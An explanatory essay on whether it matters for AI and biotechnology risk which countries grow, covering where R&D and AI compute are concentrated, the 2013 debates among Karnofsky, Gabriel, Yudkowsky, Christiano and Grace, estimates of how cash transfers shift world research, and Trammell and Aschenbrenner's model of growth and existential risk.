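# Whether it matters for the risks of emerging technologies which countries grow

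## What the question is, and where dangerous technology is developed

Economic growth affects the risks from emerging technologies, meaning fast-developing technologies whose misuse or failure could cause a global catastrophe. The main ones are artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. A growing economy pays for the research that makes these technologies more powerful, but also for vaccines, safety tests and inspectors, and for the governments and armies that will have the technology. Global growth could therefore raise or lower the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare). A further question is whether it matters which countries grow.

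Suppose that world output rises by a billion dollars a year, either all in the United States or all in Malawi, a poor and mostly agricultural country in south-eastern Africa. The American economy produces that much in less than half an hour, so few Americans would notice the change, though a little of the money would reach companies that train AI systems and laboratories that engineer viruses. In Malawi, the same sum could change what many families eat and whether the government can pay its nurses. Almost none of it would go into training advanced AI, but some might go into a public health laboratory or into keeping a shaky government solvent. In each case, how would the extra billion affect the risk from AI and the risk that somebody builds and releases an engineered pathogen?

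The comparison holds dollars equal, not percentages. If both countries grew by one per cent, almost all of the new output would be American.

### Kinds of growth and kinds of risk

Frontier growth comes from inventing and deploying new technology, as when an American company trains a more capable AI model and sells access to it. Catch-up growth comes from adopting technology and institutions that already exist elsewhere, as when Malawian farmers start using hybrid seed and mobile payments. A frontier country is one whose firms and laboratories develop the most advanced version of a technology. A country can lead in one technology while catching up in most others, so both kinds of growth often happen in the same country.

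The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year, for example, is a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, cumulative risk is H = ∫ h(t) dt, taken from now onwards, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is e^(−H). H can exceed one, so it is not a probability. If the hazard rate is constant and above zero, however low, H is infinite and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is zero.

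These two quantities can move in opposite directions. Take a hazard rate of 0.1% a year that lasts for 200 years and then falls to nothing: H is 0.2, and the chance of survival is about 82%. Now let faster growth raise the hazard rate to 0.15% but end the dangerous period after 100 years. H is 0.15 and the chance of survival rises to about 86%, even though every year of the first century is more dangerous than before. (The numbers are invented.)

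State risk lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, each year that several countries keep nuclear missiles on alert brings another chance of a false alarm. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology, as when a company first switches on an AI system that it may be unable to control. Faster growth can reduce state risk by shortening the time the world spends in a dangerous period. But the world still has to go through each transition, and it may have less time to prepare.

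### Five routes from growth to risk

Growth can speed up dangerous technology. Richer customers buy more, firms spend part of their revenue on research, and investors who expect further growth fund the rest. Growth speeds up protective technology in much the same way, including vaccines, air filtration, and methods for checking what an AI system will do before anyone deploys it. Much of the underlying research is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both benefit and harm. Advocates of differential technological development want protective technology to arrive first. Formal models of the hazard rate can also cover the case in which all technology speeds up together.

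Growth may also change willingness to pay for safety, which is the amount of consumption a person or a state will give up to lower a risk. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first did, but someone with two cars has at least as much to lose by dying. As people grow richer, they may therefore give up more for the same reduction in risk, and their governments may spend more on inspection or forbid profitable experiments.

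Growth also increases the number of states and groups able to use a technology. A country that gets richer trains more biologists and engineers, buys laboratory equipment and builds data centres, and eventually its people can do things that only a few foreign institutions could do before. Frontier growth also increases this number by making recent technology cheaper.

Finally, growth changes the chance of war and state failure. Higher incomes may give young men better prospects than joining a militia, and give a government the revenue to guard its laboratories and weapons. Growth can also shift the balance of power between rivals, which may alarm one of them. A war between frontier countries would put pressure on both to deploy new weapons before testing them properly.

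All of these effects can depend on where growth happens, but for different reasons. If every country did research in exact proportion to its output, with the same mix of dangerous and protective work, moving a billion dollars of output from the United States to Malawi would leave the world's total research unchanged. Location affects the speed of technology only because research is not proportional to output, which can be checked.

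The effect of willingness to pay depends on location because a regulator's authority is limited by jurisdiction. A richer Malawi might want stricter control of AI, but a Malawian regulator has no authority over a company in California, though it has full authority over a laboratory in Lilongwe, the capital. The spread of capability and the chance of war would depend on location even if each country's share of research matched its share of output. A country acquires a capability when it passes some threshold of money and skill, and wars break out between or within particular countries.

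### Where research, AI models and computing power are

The broadest measure of where technology is developed is spending on research and development (R&D). The best recent country figures are estimates from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN's patent agency, in *Despite the Odds, Global R&D Spending Grew Again in 2024* (2025). WIPO estimates that the world spent $2.87 trillion on R&D in 2024, in 2015 prices adjusted for what money buys in each country. China spent $785.9 billion and the United States $781.8 billion, together about 55% of the total. Japan came next with about $186 billion, and the whole European Union spent about $424 billion. Sub-Saharan Africa's share was 0.56%, double its share in 2000 but still slightly less than Egypt's. Africa as a whole accounts for 1.1% of world R&D and nearly 19% of the world's people, according to Down To Earth, an Indian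 environmental magazine.

The near-tie between China and the United States is partly due to the adjustment for local prices, which is more appropriate for researchers' salaries than for imported chips. CGTN's *Graphics* (2026) gives China's official R&D spending for 2025 as 3.93 trillion yuan, about $551 billion at market exchange rates. The estimates for many poorer countries are uncertain for a different reason. Where recent data were missing, WIPO multiplied current output by the last known ratio of R&D to output.

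R&D has grown since then, and much of the new money has gone to AI. WIPO's 2026 index forecasts that world R&D will reach $3.4 trillion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026). Real growth was 3.3% in 2025, which is too little to explain the whole increase from $2.87 trillion, so the newer total probably uses different prices. AI accounted for 53% of the value of venture capital deals in 2025 and 77% in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI driving up innovation investment, says UN* (2026). The index's co-editor, Sacha Wunsch-Vincent, said that pharmaceutical companies and other traditional big spenders were cutting back. So growth in a frontier country does not necessarily advance all its technologies at the same pace.

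These shares can change. WIPO estimates that China spent $40.7 billion on R&D in 2000, about a twentieth of what it spent in 2024. Catch-up growth can therefore bring a country to the frontier, but most poor countries show little sign of following China. The OECD's *Science, technology, innovation and capacity building* notes that R&D as a share of output has stayed flat since 2000 in the countries most in need.

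Advanced AI comes from fewer places than research in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for AI, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The count includes only models that the research institute Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advance, historical significance or heavy citation. A model is credited to every country where an author of its paper works, so some count twice. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba together released 42 of the year's 95 notable models, while universities working alone released one. China leads, however, in the number of AI papers, in citations and in patents granted.

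Computing power, or compute, is the most unevenly distributed of all. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and counts the chips that China makes itself. China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71%.

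Estimates of China's computing power are highly uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) The median estimate, 660,000, would make up about a third of all the compute in China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own count of Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because outsiders can verify so little of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also points out that a chip's location doesn't show who uses it, since customers can rent computing power over the internet. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent it abroad, with some restrictions on users and purposes, according to Epoch AI.

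Shares of compute can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that sales of new computing capacity double about every nine months. At that pace, most of the existing stock is recent, and a country that stopped buying would lose its position within a few years. Stanford HAI finds that lower-income economies have lately been prominent among those adopting national AI strategies, but large-scale computing has stayed in a handful of countries.

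Life-science research is harder to locate, and the available measures are indirect. WIPO counts more than 30,000 "deep-science" startups founded since 2000, a category that includes the life sciences as well as semiconductors, robotics and space. The United States has 12,752, China 3,466 and the United Kingdom 2,133, as Xinhua reports, and the number of such startups has grown fastest since 2020 in South and Central Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa. Agricultural science looks even less concentrated. African countries did about 8% of the world's agricultural R&D in 2023, according to UN data in Milling MEA's *Africa’s share of global agricultural R&D spending stands at 8%, Says FAO*. That is roughly seven times the continent's share of all research. Neither measure isolates the work that could produce a pandemic pathogen, but they give some reason to expect that biological skill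 has spread further than the ability to train a leading AI model.

### Why a share of output is a poor guide to a share of risk

WIPO's figures can also be used to estimate rough shares of world output, by dividing each country's R&D spending by its ratio of R&D to output. By this estimate, the United States has about 16% and China about 21%, adjusted for local purchasing power. The table compares these shares with measures more closely related to dangerous technology.

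| Share of world total | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 2024 | 16% | 21% | calculated from WIPO |
| R&D spending, 2024 | 27% | 27% | WIPO |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 53% | 32% | calculated from Stanford HAI |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | Epoch AI |

The United States has seven times as much compute as China, though China would look like the larger source of AI risk if judged by economic output alone. Output and technological activity are also mismatched in other countries. Indonesia produces about 2.6% of world output and does about 0.4% of the world's R&D, while South Korea, with a smaller economy, does more than 4% (both again calculated from WIPO's estimates).

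A country's share of compute does not measure its share of risk. American companies and universities also do much protective research, so the country with the most dangerous projects may also supply most of the defences. A few boards and laboratory directors make the most important decisions in AI, and national totals are a poor measure of how careful they are. In biology, a single badly run laboratory could start an epidemic, even in a country that spends very little on research.

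People can also use a technology far from where it was developed. In 2025, the second most common way to release a notable AI model, after paid access through a programming interface, was with what Stanford HAI classes as unrestricted open weights, which anybody may download, alter and pass on. A group in a country that has never trained a large model can run one of these if it has the skill and equipment, which catch-up growth supplies.

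The share of extra output spent on R&D may also differ from a country's average. A billion dollars from selling AI services, for example, would fund far more AI research than a billion from tourism. At its average of 3.45%, the United States would spend about $34.5 million of an extra billion dollars of output on R&D. Ethiopia, a poor country for which WIPO does have an estimate, would spend $2.7 million at its average of 0.27%. If Malawi resembles Ethiopia, a billion dollars of growth there would bring about $32 million less research each year than the same growth in the United States. That difference is roughly one part in 90,000 of the world's R&D, and only some of that research would be dangerous, while some would be protective. It is unclear whether so small a difference would raise or lower risk. A comparison would also have to include how the extra billion would affect laboratory safety,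 military capability and political stability in Malawi, where a billion dollars is a great deal of money.

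## Moving money from a rich country to a poor one

In 2013, a disagreement arose over whether charities slow down technology by moving money from rich countries to poor ones. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the American charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued in its post *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* that faster development probably makes the world safer overall. A reader, Alexander Gabriel, commented that GiveWell's recommendations seemed "unusually good at *slowing* technological change" because they moved money from rich economies, which do most of the world's research, to economies that do almost none. He knew of no better legal way to increase development while slowing technology.

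When Karnofsky asked for an explanation, Gabriel cited the Keynesian multiplier. When somebody spends $100 in a shop, the shopkeeper spends part of it on wages and stock, the staff spend part of their wages, and so on. Total output can rise by more than $100, at least if the economy has idle workers and equipment. In the United States, some of this later spending funds research, but in Africa very little would. A donor who gives through GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, therefore moves the later rounds of spending abroad too. Gabriel pointed out that burning the money would also keep it from American laboratories, but a donation helps a poor country develop as well.

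Gabriel wrote that the result would be close to ideal for someone who thought technological change was largely bad and human development was good. He did not claim that slower technology was good, and was himself interested in encouraging some technologies and discouraging others.

Karnofsky granted that the analysis probably held to some degree, but he called it a very particular and indirect pathway. He thought that faster development in poor countries would reduce catastrophic risk in other ways. He also counted any loss of innovation as a downside of the donation. Another reader, William Eden, noted that poor countries use technology that rich countries develop, so they might also suffer from that loss. Mobile phones, for example, let them skip building a great deal of infrastructure.

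### Why slower growth might buy time

Gabriel gave one reason to welcome a delay. If the world must go through one year with a 50% chance of destruction, he would rather it came when he was 41 than when he was 40. The delay would give people alive now an extra year of safety, but the chance of destruction would still be 50%.

A more ambitious argument is that delay makes the catastrophe less likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), a month before the GiveWell exchange. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, a very capable system whose goals fit human welfare and continue to do so as the system improves itself. An unfriendly AI is similarly capable but lacks such goals.

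Yudkowsky accepted that economic growth explains much of the difference between modern and medieval life. If the future held only steady technological progress, he would still have called growth good. His worry was a race between the two kinds of AI:

1. The future depends mainly on whether somebody builds friendly AI before somebody else builds unfriendly AI.
2. Friendly AI requires a theory of how a system can improve itself without losing its goals. Each insight builds on earlier ones, so the work is serial: a thousand researchers cannot do in a year what ten researchers could do in a century.
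3. Unfriendly AI can do without the theory. Many teams can work on different parts at once, and somebody can combine the parts without fully understanding the result.
4. Unfriendly AI probably also gains more from raw computing power, which a richer world can buy in larger amounts.
5. Faster growth therefore helps unfriendly AI more. Slower growth might move its arrival from, say, 2035 to 2055, and give the theorists twenty more years.

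Yudkowsky acknowledged that growth would also fund more safety research, but it would fund AI research in general too, and he thought most of that was leading towards unfriendly AI. He asked whether a conscientious person should take or refuse opportunities to speed up the world economy. He did not propose deliberately slowing it, which he considered risky and ineffectual.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave a numerical example of the race in the discussion under the post. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, while the world does 10 units a year on unfriendly AI and one on friendly AI. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 36 years (Dai rounded this to 35).

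In both cases, the friendly project has completed only 100 of its 2,000 units when the unfriendly one finishes. Growth changes when the friendly project loses, but not by how much. The extra 64 years help only if they allow something to happen that growth does not speed up as much, such as serial thought or a change in how many people take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky hoped for the latter, because the community concerned about such risks was growing faster than the economy. The commenter owencb considered this the strongest argument that growth might be bad, but added that the community might also grow faster in a richer world. The argument holds only if that effect is weak, and nobody in the discussion knew how to measure it.

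### Two objections: the size of the effect and its direction

Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, thought the argument required too many claims to be true. The choice between friendly and unfriendly AI had to be the most important influence on future welfare. AI had to arrive quite soon, with relevant work already under way. A theory of stable goals had to be the main factor in the outcome, and the serial nature of the problem had to be the main obstacle to developing that theory. A 1% boost to the economy in one year had to noticeably change how much AI work people did in parallel. Christiano gave none of these claims more than an even chance and put the chance that all were true below 1%.

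Christiano guessed that even if they were all true, a year in which the economy was 1% more productive would make the future only about 0.002% worse. With a 1% chance that the argument is right, the expected loss is 0.00002%, or one part in five million. He expected other effects of growth to be far larger. Growth speeds up most things that people are trying to do, including education, science and better government, but he did not think it speeds up wars and accidents as much. A faster-growing world would therefore go through fewer wars before it reached any given level of technology, and he thought this benefit alone was several orders of magnitude larger than the harm.

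Yudkowsky answered that anybody can make an event look unlikely by dividing one route to it into enough steps and ignoring the other routes. A list of everything that supposedly had to go right for a moon landing would make the landing look impossible, though some steps would turn out to be unnecessary. He thought one of Christiano's claims was irrelevant and two others were the same claim. He gave odds of between five and ten to one that the future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI, between two and four to one that friendly AI needs more serial work, and at least ten to one that growth affects AI research. Converting these odds to probabilities and multiplying them, with ten to one for the last, gives the argument about a 50% to 66% chance of being right.

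The gap between 1% and 66% matters less than it seems, because if Christiano's guess of 0.002% is right, Yudkowsky's odds raise the expected loss only to about one part in 100,000, which other effects could still outweigh. Yudkowsky was mainly asking whether growth makes AI safer or more dangerous, and he wanted Christiano to describe a specific way growth would make it safer. Christiano's examples were fairly general: better-educated people are more likely to delay a dangerous system, and governments that aren't distracted by war are more likely to coordinate. Yudkowsky found such stories fragile, but he conceded that the many good effects of growth might together reverse the direction of the effect. He wrote that the debate had made him question his conclusion but not reject it.

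Katja Grace, who later founded the research group AI Impacts, accepted the rest of Yudkowsky's argument but thought he had the direction of the effect wrong. If an economy grows without much growth in population, each person gets more done in a lifetime, which Grace compared to everybody having more hours in the day. A researcher who has better tools and spends less time on driving and chores can finish work that would otherwise have needed several people. Research then becomes less parallel, which should help work that depends on one person following a long line of thought.

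Christiano agreed with her. About the same number of people would be working on AI at any given moment, so growth would not change how much work they did in parallel, but each person would contribute a larger share of the whole project. Yudkowsky's conclusion would hold only if the number of people working at the same time mattered several times as much as the number who worked on the project over its whole course.

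Grace's objection works well for general improvements in productivity, but less well when growth draws people and money from other industries into AI. Christiano expected only a little of this shift, which was a more natural assumption in 2013 than in the first half of 2026, when most venture capital went to AI. Her objection also doesn't address Yudkowsky's fourth step, since richer companies can still buy more chips even if researchers become more productive.

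Christiano also argued that the direct effect of growth on AI depends on how close the growth is to AI research. Growth in 1600 or 1800 affected today's AI mostly through schools, institutions and the general state of knowledge. By the same reasoning, extra output in California affects AI research more directly than extra output in a Kenyan village.

### Growth in countries that do little research

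A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that people who are pessimistic about future technology, and who care most about people alive today, should generally prefer slower growth unless its benefits are very large. But the commenter considered growth in the poorest countries good, because it contributes negligibly to research and because national economies are relatively self-contained. On this view, Yudkowsky's argument is no reason to oppose growth in Malawi.

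The claim about self-contained economies is the weaker of the two. Poor countries import phones, medicines and machinery, and some of the revenue goes to companies that do research. A country that does little research itself can therefore still help pay for research elsewhere, although the sums are small compared with what rich customers spend.

John Halstead later reached a similar view about AI. *Growth and the case against randomista development*, which he wrote with Hauke Hillebrandt and which appears under the name Hauke, argued that research and advocacy for growth in low- and middle-income countries might do more good per dollar than "randomista" development. That term means aid that researchers can test in randomised trials, such as the health programmes GiveWell recommends. In the discussion that followed, Halstead considered whether growth in these countries would increase existential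 risk. He noted the common view that AI and biotechnology account for most of the risk this century, but found it hard to see how development there could affect the risk from AI. He thought advanced biological research would probably also stay in rich countries, while growth would strengthen the health systems of poor ones.

Halstead treated China as an exception, and it is a large one because China was a middle-income country when he wrote. Growth in low-income countries can affect AI very differently from growth in middle-income ones, and his claim is most secure for places such as Malawi, which have few AI researchers and little computing power. Halstead was enthusiastic about growth, but he did not think that promoting it was the best way to improve the long-term future.

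### Beckstead's claim about lives in rich countries

If innovation in rich countries is good for the long-term future, the fact that it happens there supports a different conclusion. Nick Beckstead's philosophy thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argues that what matters most is how humanity's descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. An action can have "proximate benefits", such as keeping somebody alive, and indirect consequences, called "ripple effects". MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013) explains that ripple effects can determine the path of human development because many outcomes depend on what came before.

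Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a poor country may have much smaller ripple effects than saving one in a rich country, because rich countries have more innovation and their workers produce more. He therefore found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important, other things being equal. He added that the two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards.

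Beckstead and Gabriel both start from the fact that rich countries do most of the research. Whether this is a reason to favour people in rich countries or in poor ones depends on whether faster technology is good. It favours people in rich countries if more research improves the long-term future, but people in poor ones if more research makes a catastrophe more likely.

Critics returned to the passage in 2021, after the philosopher Émile Torres had used it to argue that concern for the far future favours giving to the rich over giving to the poor. Some objected that other things are very far from equal. Saving a life in a poor country costs orders of magnitude less, so the same donation saves many more people. This is a strong practical objection, though it doesn't settle the theoretical question. Research spending per person is about 180 times as high in the United States as in Sub-Saharan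 Africa, based on WIPO's figures and rough population totals. That gap could offset a hundredfold difference in cost if every life saved added the average amount of research for its region and research were the only ripple effect that mattered, but neither condition is realistic. Research depends heavily on universities, companies and public budgets, and saving one person doesn't enlarge these in proportion.

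Others argued that a conclusion that might lead people to neglect global poverty ought to have strong historical or empirical support, and that the passage offered only general observations about innovation and productivity. One reader thought that inequality has often contributed to instability. If so, helping people in rich countries at the expense of people in poor ones could have harmful ripple effects that Beckstead's comparison omits. Another warned that powerful people have long used such arguments to justify global inequality.

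Readers who defended Beckstead pointed out that the passage is one paragraph of a long thesis and that he was giving a tenth of his graduate stipend to charities working on global poverty. The thesis sets aside moral considerations other than the consequences of actions. A defender also observed that the region with the largest ripple effects changes over time. In the twelfth century, the argument would have favoured someone in what is now Turkey, which was far ahead of war-torn Britain in science and engineering. Mongol invasions wiped out much of that lead a century later, so even a correct judgement about where innovation was happening could have been a poor guide to the long term.

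### How much research a billion-dollar transfer would move

Gabriel didn't know how to calculate the size of his effect, but as a rule of thumb he suggested assuming that extra spending reaches each sector in proportion to its share of the economy, then allowing for the multiplier. The first step requires only the difference in research intensity (research spending as a share of output) between the two countries.

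If the rich country spends a share of its output on research that is three percentage points higher than the poor country's, and the world spends $3 trillion a year on research, then moving $1 billion of output from the rich economy to the poor one reduces research by $30 million. That is one part in 100,000 of the world's total, or about five minutes of one year's research. With the American and Ethiopian averages for 2024, the loss is $31.8 million, or just under six minutes. With the larger research total forecast for 2026, it is again about five minutes.

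A gift of $1 billion does not necessarily reduce American output by $1 billion, however, or raise output in the poor country by the same amount. The best evidence on the receiving side comes from an experiment in western Kenya. Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer, Edward Miguel and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied what happened when GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive money. About two thirds of villages received it in some areas and one third in others, which let the researchers measure effects on neighbours as well as on recipients.

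Prices barely rose, even though the money was worth over 15% of the local economy's yearly output. Households that received nothing also spent more, because recipients bought goods and services from local businesses. The researchers estimated that each dollar transferred raised local output by about $2.50. An effect this large is plausible if local businesses had spare capacity, such as a mill that could grind more maize without a second machine.

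The change in world research can then be written as

ΔR = T × (m_p × r_p − m_r × r_r),

where T is the size of the transfer, r_p and r_r are research intensity in the poor and the rich country, and m_p and m_r are the changes in output for each dollar that arrives or leaves. The table uses Ethiopia's research intensity and the Kenyan multiplier, a rough combination meant to represent a poor country in general. The American multipliers are assumptions.

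| American output lost per dollar given | Output gained per dollar received | Change in world research | As a share of one year's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1.00 | −$31.8 million | 5.8 minutes less |
| $1.00 | $2.50 | −$27.8 million | 5.1 minutes less |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | −$79.5 million | 14.6 minutes less |
| $0 | $2.50 | +$6.8 million | 1.2 minutes more |

The Kenyan multiplier makes little difference, because Kenya's research intensity is so low that it is still small when multiplied by two and a half. The American multiplier matters much more, and in the last row it reverses Gabriel's conclusion. If American output falls by less than about 20 cents for each dollar given away, the transfer slightly increases world research.

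The American multiplier could well be small. Gabriel assumed an economy with idle resources. When the economy is near full employment, a small fall in one kind of spending frees workers and materials for other uses, and the central bank can lower interest rates if total spending weakens. When a charity exchanges dollars for Kenyan shillings, whoever buys the dollars can also use them to pay for American exports or invest in American assets. Americans as a group consume less, but they may produce about as much as before.

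How the donor would otherwise have used the money could matter more than either multiplier. Giving up a holiday takes almost nothing away from research, but selling shares in an AI company or cancelling a gift to a university laboratory may take away more. If the entire billion would otherwise have paid for research, the direct loss would be about three hours' worth of the world's annual research spending. The proportional loss to AI research could be greater, because a billion dollars is a larger share of AI research than of all research. If the donor would otherwise have funded safety work, the transfer would make AI more dangerous by slowing the development of protections.

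The calculation also assumes that all research spending produces the same kind of progress. A dollar may pay for a better battery, a vaccine or a more capable AI model, and the mix differs between countries. WIPO's total is in 2015 prices, whereas the gift is in current dollars, so the estimate of six minutes is probably somewhat too high. The calculation leaves out what happens if a one-off gift helps a country keep growing. Children who stay in school longer may become researchers at home or abroad, and a country that catches up may eventually do a great deal of research itself, as China has.

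### Whether a few minutes matter

If the lost research is typical of all research, a six-minute loss delays technology by about six minutes. In Yudkowsky's argument, safety researchers then have six more minutes before unfriendly AI arrives, while in Karnofsky's, the world waits six minutes longer for protective technology.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, an invented figure, and the delay lengthens the dangerous period by six minutes. This raises the chance of catastrophe by about one in 90 million, or about 90 expected deaths in a world of slightly more than eight billion people. If the delay instead shortened the dangerous period by six minutes, it would prevent the same number of expected deaths. Ignoring delivery costs, the billion dollars would give $1,000 each to a million households.

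Beckstead would consider 90 expected deaths a severe undercount, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everybody who might have lived later. Counting future people makes a one-in-90-million change in risk far more important. But it equally increases the importance of every other effect the billion dollars has on the risk of extinction, including effects through health systems, political stability and the number of people able to make a pathogen. Karnofsky replies that development in poor countries reduces risk in other ways, and even a very small reduction would outweigh the change in research. A similarly small increase in risk would make the transfer dangerous.

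## A model in which all technology advances faster together

Karnofsky's case for growth did not depend on where it happens. In the GiveWell post, he compared a world that develops a little faster with one that develops a little slower, and assumed that both would keep developing. Faster development might let somebody design a highly dangerous synthetic pathogen sooner, but it would also bring forward the technology and money for dealing with one. Suppose the pathogen would otherwise become possible in 20 years and the remedy in 40. If everything happens twice as fast, they arrive in 10 and 20 years, and the dangerous period lasts 10 years instead of 20.

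Karnofsky thought several other risks supported the same conclusion. Technology helps people prepare for asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and is unlikely to make them worse. He also believed that much of the danger comes from risks nobody has yet imagined, and a richer world has more resources to handle them. He was less sure about climate change, because growth increases emissions as well as the money for clean energy and adaptation.

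Karnofsky allowed two exceptions. Growth in particularly dangerous technologies can increase overall risk. Slower development could also be safer if people have identified a danger before it is technically possible and have a promising plan that needs time. He knew of no compelling example of the second exception in 2013. Yudkowsky believed AI was one, although his plan required a theory that nobody had worked out.

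### Adding up risk by level of technology

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, puts a similar argument in mathematical form. Aschenbrenner wrote a forerunner of the paper alone in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study sector-neutral acceleration, which speeds up all technologies, both dangerous and protective, in the same proportion.

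The first model contains no policy. The hazard rate h depends only on A, the world's level of technology, which rises without limit. Each level of technology includes dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and defences, such as the ability to detect new diseases and make vaccines. As before, H is cumulative risk and the chance of survival is e^(−H).

Cumulative risk is normally a sum over time, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner rewrite it as a sum over levels of technology:

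H = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A) / Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology rises. Dividing by the speed gives the time that the world spends at each level. For example, suppose technology takes ten years to rise from 100 to 110, and the hazard rate during those years is 0.1% a year. This stretch adds 0.01 to H. If technology rises twice as fast, the same stretch takes five years and adds only 0.005.

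Acceleration can still make the next decade more dangerous, because the world reaches riskier levels of technology sooner. It improves the chance of long-run survival because the world would have to pass through those levels anyway.

The benefit requires H to be finite, so the hazard rate must eventually fall towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary acceleration cannot prevent it. A permanent acceleration can sometimes prevent it, if advanced technology is safer but the world was approaching it too slowly.

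If technology stops advancing in this model, catastrophe is eventually certain because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. Each year might be safer than a year today, but humanity would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century. With enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

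A temporary boom is different from an acceleration. If technology in use rises above its trend for a few years and then falls back, the world spends those years at a different and possibly more dangerous level, but does not skip any part of its path.

### Why risk might rise and then fall

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. The most that people could consume is A, and the planner lets them consume a share x of it:

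C = A x

h = h̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

Here C is consumption and h̄ is a constant. When x is 1, people use every technology fully. A lower x might represent bans on risky production or spending on pandemic detection.

The condition α > 0 means that new technology always adds danger if policy stays the same, which is a pessimistic assumption. The condition β > α means that people could reduce the hazard rate by holding consumption constant and devoting all further gains to safety. The condition β > 1 means that safety has diminishing returns, so the first sacrifices of consumption achieve more than later ones.

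The planner's choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The model measures the benefit of consumption by

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

so an extra dollar is worth C^(−γ). With γ = 1.5, doubling consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by about 65%. Whenever γ is above 1, there is also a ceiling on how much good consumption can do, however rich people become.

Once the planner starts to sacrifice consumption, the last bit of safety must be worth what it costs. This requires

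C^(1−γ) = β h v, or h = C^(1−γ) / (β v),

where v is the expected value of civilisation's future, with later years discounted. If γ is above 1, C^(1−γ) shrinks as consumption grows. The value of the future approaches a ceiling, so the hazard rate has to fall. With γ = 1.5 and v near its ceiling, quadrupling consumption halves the hazard rate.

The hazard rate falls fast enough for long-run survival only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, it falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, so cumulative risk is still infinite. Below 1, it settles at a constant above zero. Faster growth can then bring the catastrophe closer, because a world that stagnated at a low and fairly safe level of technology might last much longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics.

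At first people are poor, so extra consumption is valuable to them and the future is worth less than it will be later. The planner therefore accepts more danger, keeping x at 1, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Eventually the planner begins to reduce x, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

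Risk can rise and then fall at any discount rate, so this planner does not need to care much about distant generations, though a less patient planner starts regulating later. Expected growth also justifies more protection now, because it makes the future more valuable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that none of this is an argument against regulation. Growth makes the world safer in their model largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

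### A ten-year leap

The simulation starts in 1949 and treats its 75th year as the present. Technology grows by 2% a year, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, and the other parameters are α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5. The hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year, peaks around year 100 and then declines. The chance of surviving from the present onwards is about 65%.

Now suppose technology suddenly jumps ten years ahead, which is a rise of about 22%, and then continues to grow at 2%. The world skips the risk that it would have faced during those ten years:

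0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011.

The probability of survival is therefore multiplied by e^0.011, or about 1.011, which raises it from 65% to roughly 65.7%. This would be a very large benefit if extinction is as bad as Beckstead thinks, but it would require the whole world to make a decade of progress at once.

The 65% chance of survival is an illustration rather than a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the current hazard rate from an often-cited figure by Nicholas Stern and chose some of the other values to make the rise and fall easy to see. With these values, most of the risk also lies in the distant future. A 65% chance of survival corresponds to an H of 0.43, of which only about 0.03 comes before the peak. After the peak, the hazard rate eventually declines by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. By then, people are giving up more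 than half of each year's potential growth in consumption for safety. The chance of survival in the simulation depends mainly on whether people would accept that sacrifice for centuries.

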